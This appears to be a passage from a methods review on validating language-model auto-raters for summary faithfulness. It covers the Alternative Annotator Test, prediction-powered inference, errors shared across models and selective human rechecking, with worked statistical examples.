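Perfect agreement is too much to ask of a model, since people do not agree perfectly either. Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead ask whether a model agrees with a group of annotators nearly as well as one of its members does. The test has five steps:

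1. Several people and the model label the same claims.
2. The researcher sets one person, A, aside. On each claim, whichever of A and the model agrees with more of the remaining people does better. If they agree with equally many, the claim is a tie.
3. Each claim scores 1 if A did better, −1 if the model did better and 0 for a tie. The average of these scores is d̄.
4. A t-test checks whether d̄ is significantly below a margin ε, which is how much worse the model may be in return for being cheaper. If it is, the model "wins" against A.
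5. The researcher repeats this for every person. If the model wins against at least half of them, it may replace a human annotator.

The test statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of claims.

Suppose three readers label 100 claims. Reader A does better than the model on 5 claims, the model does better on 3, and they tie on the other 92. The mean difference d̄ is then 0.02, and the standard deviation s is 0.28. The model easily wins the comparison with a margin of 0.1, where t is −2.8, but does not win with no margin, where t is 0.7.

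Researchers should choose the margin carefully when few claims are false. If 10% of the claims were false, a program that accepts every claim would typically produce these same counts against three of the imaginary readers. It would tie with A whenever A accepted a claim, and would usually pass the test with a margin of 0.1 without finding any errors. A study of book summaries should use a much smaller margin, or run the test on equal numbers of true and false claims, where the same program would clearly lose.

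The test also requires the people the model is supposed to replace. With only two readers, one person's labels would be the standard for judging both the other reader and the model, so a book study should ideally have at least three people who know the same novel. It would need them only for a trial on a few books, after which the model could label the rest. But a model that passes the trial when one summarizer's errors are obvious may still miss subtle errors from another summarizer.

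Different books will usually have different readers, so there may be no single reader who labelled claims about all of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a version of the test that doesn't need shared annotators. It tests whether agreement over all the human annotations falls significantly below the human level when the model is used. Measuring the human level still requires some claims to have more than one human label.

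### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

A study that needs only an error rate can use a model without replacing people entirely. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many model labels with a smaller number of human ones:

1. The model labels all the claims.
2. People label a random sample of the same claims.
3. The researcher subtracts the model's error rate for the summaries in that sample from the human one.
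4. The researcher adds this difference to the model's rate for all the claims.

For example, a model checks 3,000 claims and rejects 12% of them, and readers label a sample of 300 from the full set. In the sample, the model rejects 15 claims that the readers accept and accepts 9 that they reject. It therefore rejects six more claims than the readers do, which is 2% of the sample, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 2% = 10%.

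The standard error has one part for each set of labels:

SE = √(v₁ / N + v₂ / n)

Here N is the number of claims the model labelled, n is the number people labelled, v₁ is the variance of the model's labels and v₂ is the variance of the differences between the human and model labels. In the example, this gives an interval of about ±3.4 percentage points.

The 300 human labels alone would give the same interval, so adding the model's labels did not narrow it. The model disagreed with the readers on 8% of the claims, as Claude 3 Opus did in FABLES, which is too often to help when only about 10% of claims are false. If it had disagreed on 9 of the 300 claims instead of 24, the interval would have shrunk to about ±2.3 points. Getting that precision from people alone would take nearly 700 labels.

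Spread over 26 books, 300 labels come to 11 or 12 per book, or about an hour's work for each reader. But every book still needs a reader, and the interval should allow for differences between books. The result is an error rate for the whole set, not a corrected label for each claim. The method also corrects the model towards the human labels, so if the readers overlook a fifth of the false claims, the corrected estimate will be wrong in the same way.

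### Errors that models share

A model that treats an unreliable narrator's account as fact when it writes a summary may make the same mistake when it checks one, and so approve the false claim. An auto-rater with this weakness would also favour its own summaries, because it would be better at catching other models' errors than its own.

FABLES cannot show how common this is because it has too few relevant errors. Claude 3 Opus was both the most faithful summarizer and the best auto-rater, but at its overall error rate, its summaries of the seven test books would have contained only about three unfaithful claims. In HAMLET, GPT-4o wrote some of the summaries, judged all of them, and received the highest overall score for faithfulness. It may have written the best summaries, or it may have rated its own too leniently. The paper gives only one figure for GPT-4o's agreement with the experts,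 and separate figures for each summarizer would help to show whether it was lenient.

Using a different model as the checker is a sensible precaution. For *CLIPPER*, Claude wrote the claims and GPT-4o validated them, partly to limit this kind of bias. When the researchers reviewed 72 pairs of claims, they disagreed with GPT-4o about only one. But GPT-4o could check the claims only against a chapter outline that Claude had also written. When the researchers compared 66 of the pipeline's claims with the books, they found 9.1% invalid.

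Different models can also make the same mistake. The five judges that Zhang and colleagues used had error rates between 10% and 29% on single sentences. If each judge wrongly flagged a fifth of sound sentences, independently of the others, all five would flag about one sound sentence in 3,000. In one of the collections, which had about 1,400 sentences, a human annotator reviewed 28 unanimous flags and did not confirm 6 of them. Some of those six sentences may have been unclear rather than sound, but independent errors would be unlikely to produce that many. Three of the five judges were from the same model family, Qwen.

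*LongNovel* tested majority votes among three models. On the longest texts, a vote by DeepSeek-v4-flash, GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.82, slightly below DeepSeek alone. This is only weak evidence that the models share errors. Three models with those individual scores would reach only about 0.84 even if their errors were independent, because the two weaker models can outvote the strongest.

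A book study can check an auto-rater by comparing its labels with human labels separately for each summarizer. If the auto-rater misses many more errors in summaries by its own model family than in other summaries, researchers should not use its labels to decide which model is the most faithful.

### Choosing claims for a person to recheck

A model that is too unreliable to replace a reader can still save the reader time. Metropolitansky and Larson's method becomes stricter if it stops at the first negative verdict instead of the third:

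| Stops after | Unsupported claims caught | Flagged claims that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| One negative verdict | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| Three negative verdicts in a row | 70.8% | 75.6% |

The stricter setting makes a poor second reader because more than half of its rejections are wrong. It is much better at selecting claims for a person to check. Based on the percentages, it flagged about 188 of roughly 700 claims, including 83 of the 96 unsupported ones. A reader who checked only the flagged claims would do about a quarter of the work and see most of the errors.

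For a dataset the size of FABLES, that would mean about 840 claims and $1,400 in labelling fees instead of $5,200. The cost of finding people who know the books would stay the same. The method also lists the sentences it relied on. A program copies these from the text, so the model cannot invent them. They help a reader find the right scene, but they may not be enough for someone who has not read the novel to check the claim.

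If a study already has one reader per book, the model can label the same claims, and a person can recheck those on which the reader and the model disagree. That person should not see the model's reasons at first. Karpinska and colleagues found that models often gave inaccurate explanations even when their labels were correct, and StorySumm's freelancers wrongly rejected 15 summaries after reading GPT-4's list of possible errors. Some false alarms are easy to remove before the recheck. In *LongNovel*, models sometimes reported an error and then offered a "correction" identical to the original sentence, which was usually faithful.

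The reader should also label a random sample of the claims that the model did not flag. In Metropolitansky and Larson's data, about 13 of roughly 520 unflagged claims (2.5%) were unsupported. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain two or three unsupported claims, so a much higher count would suggest that the model was missing more.
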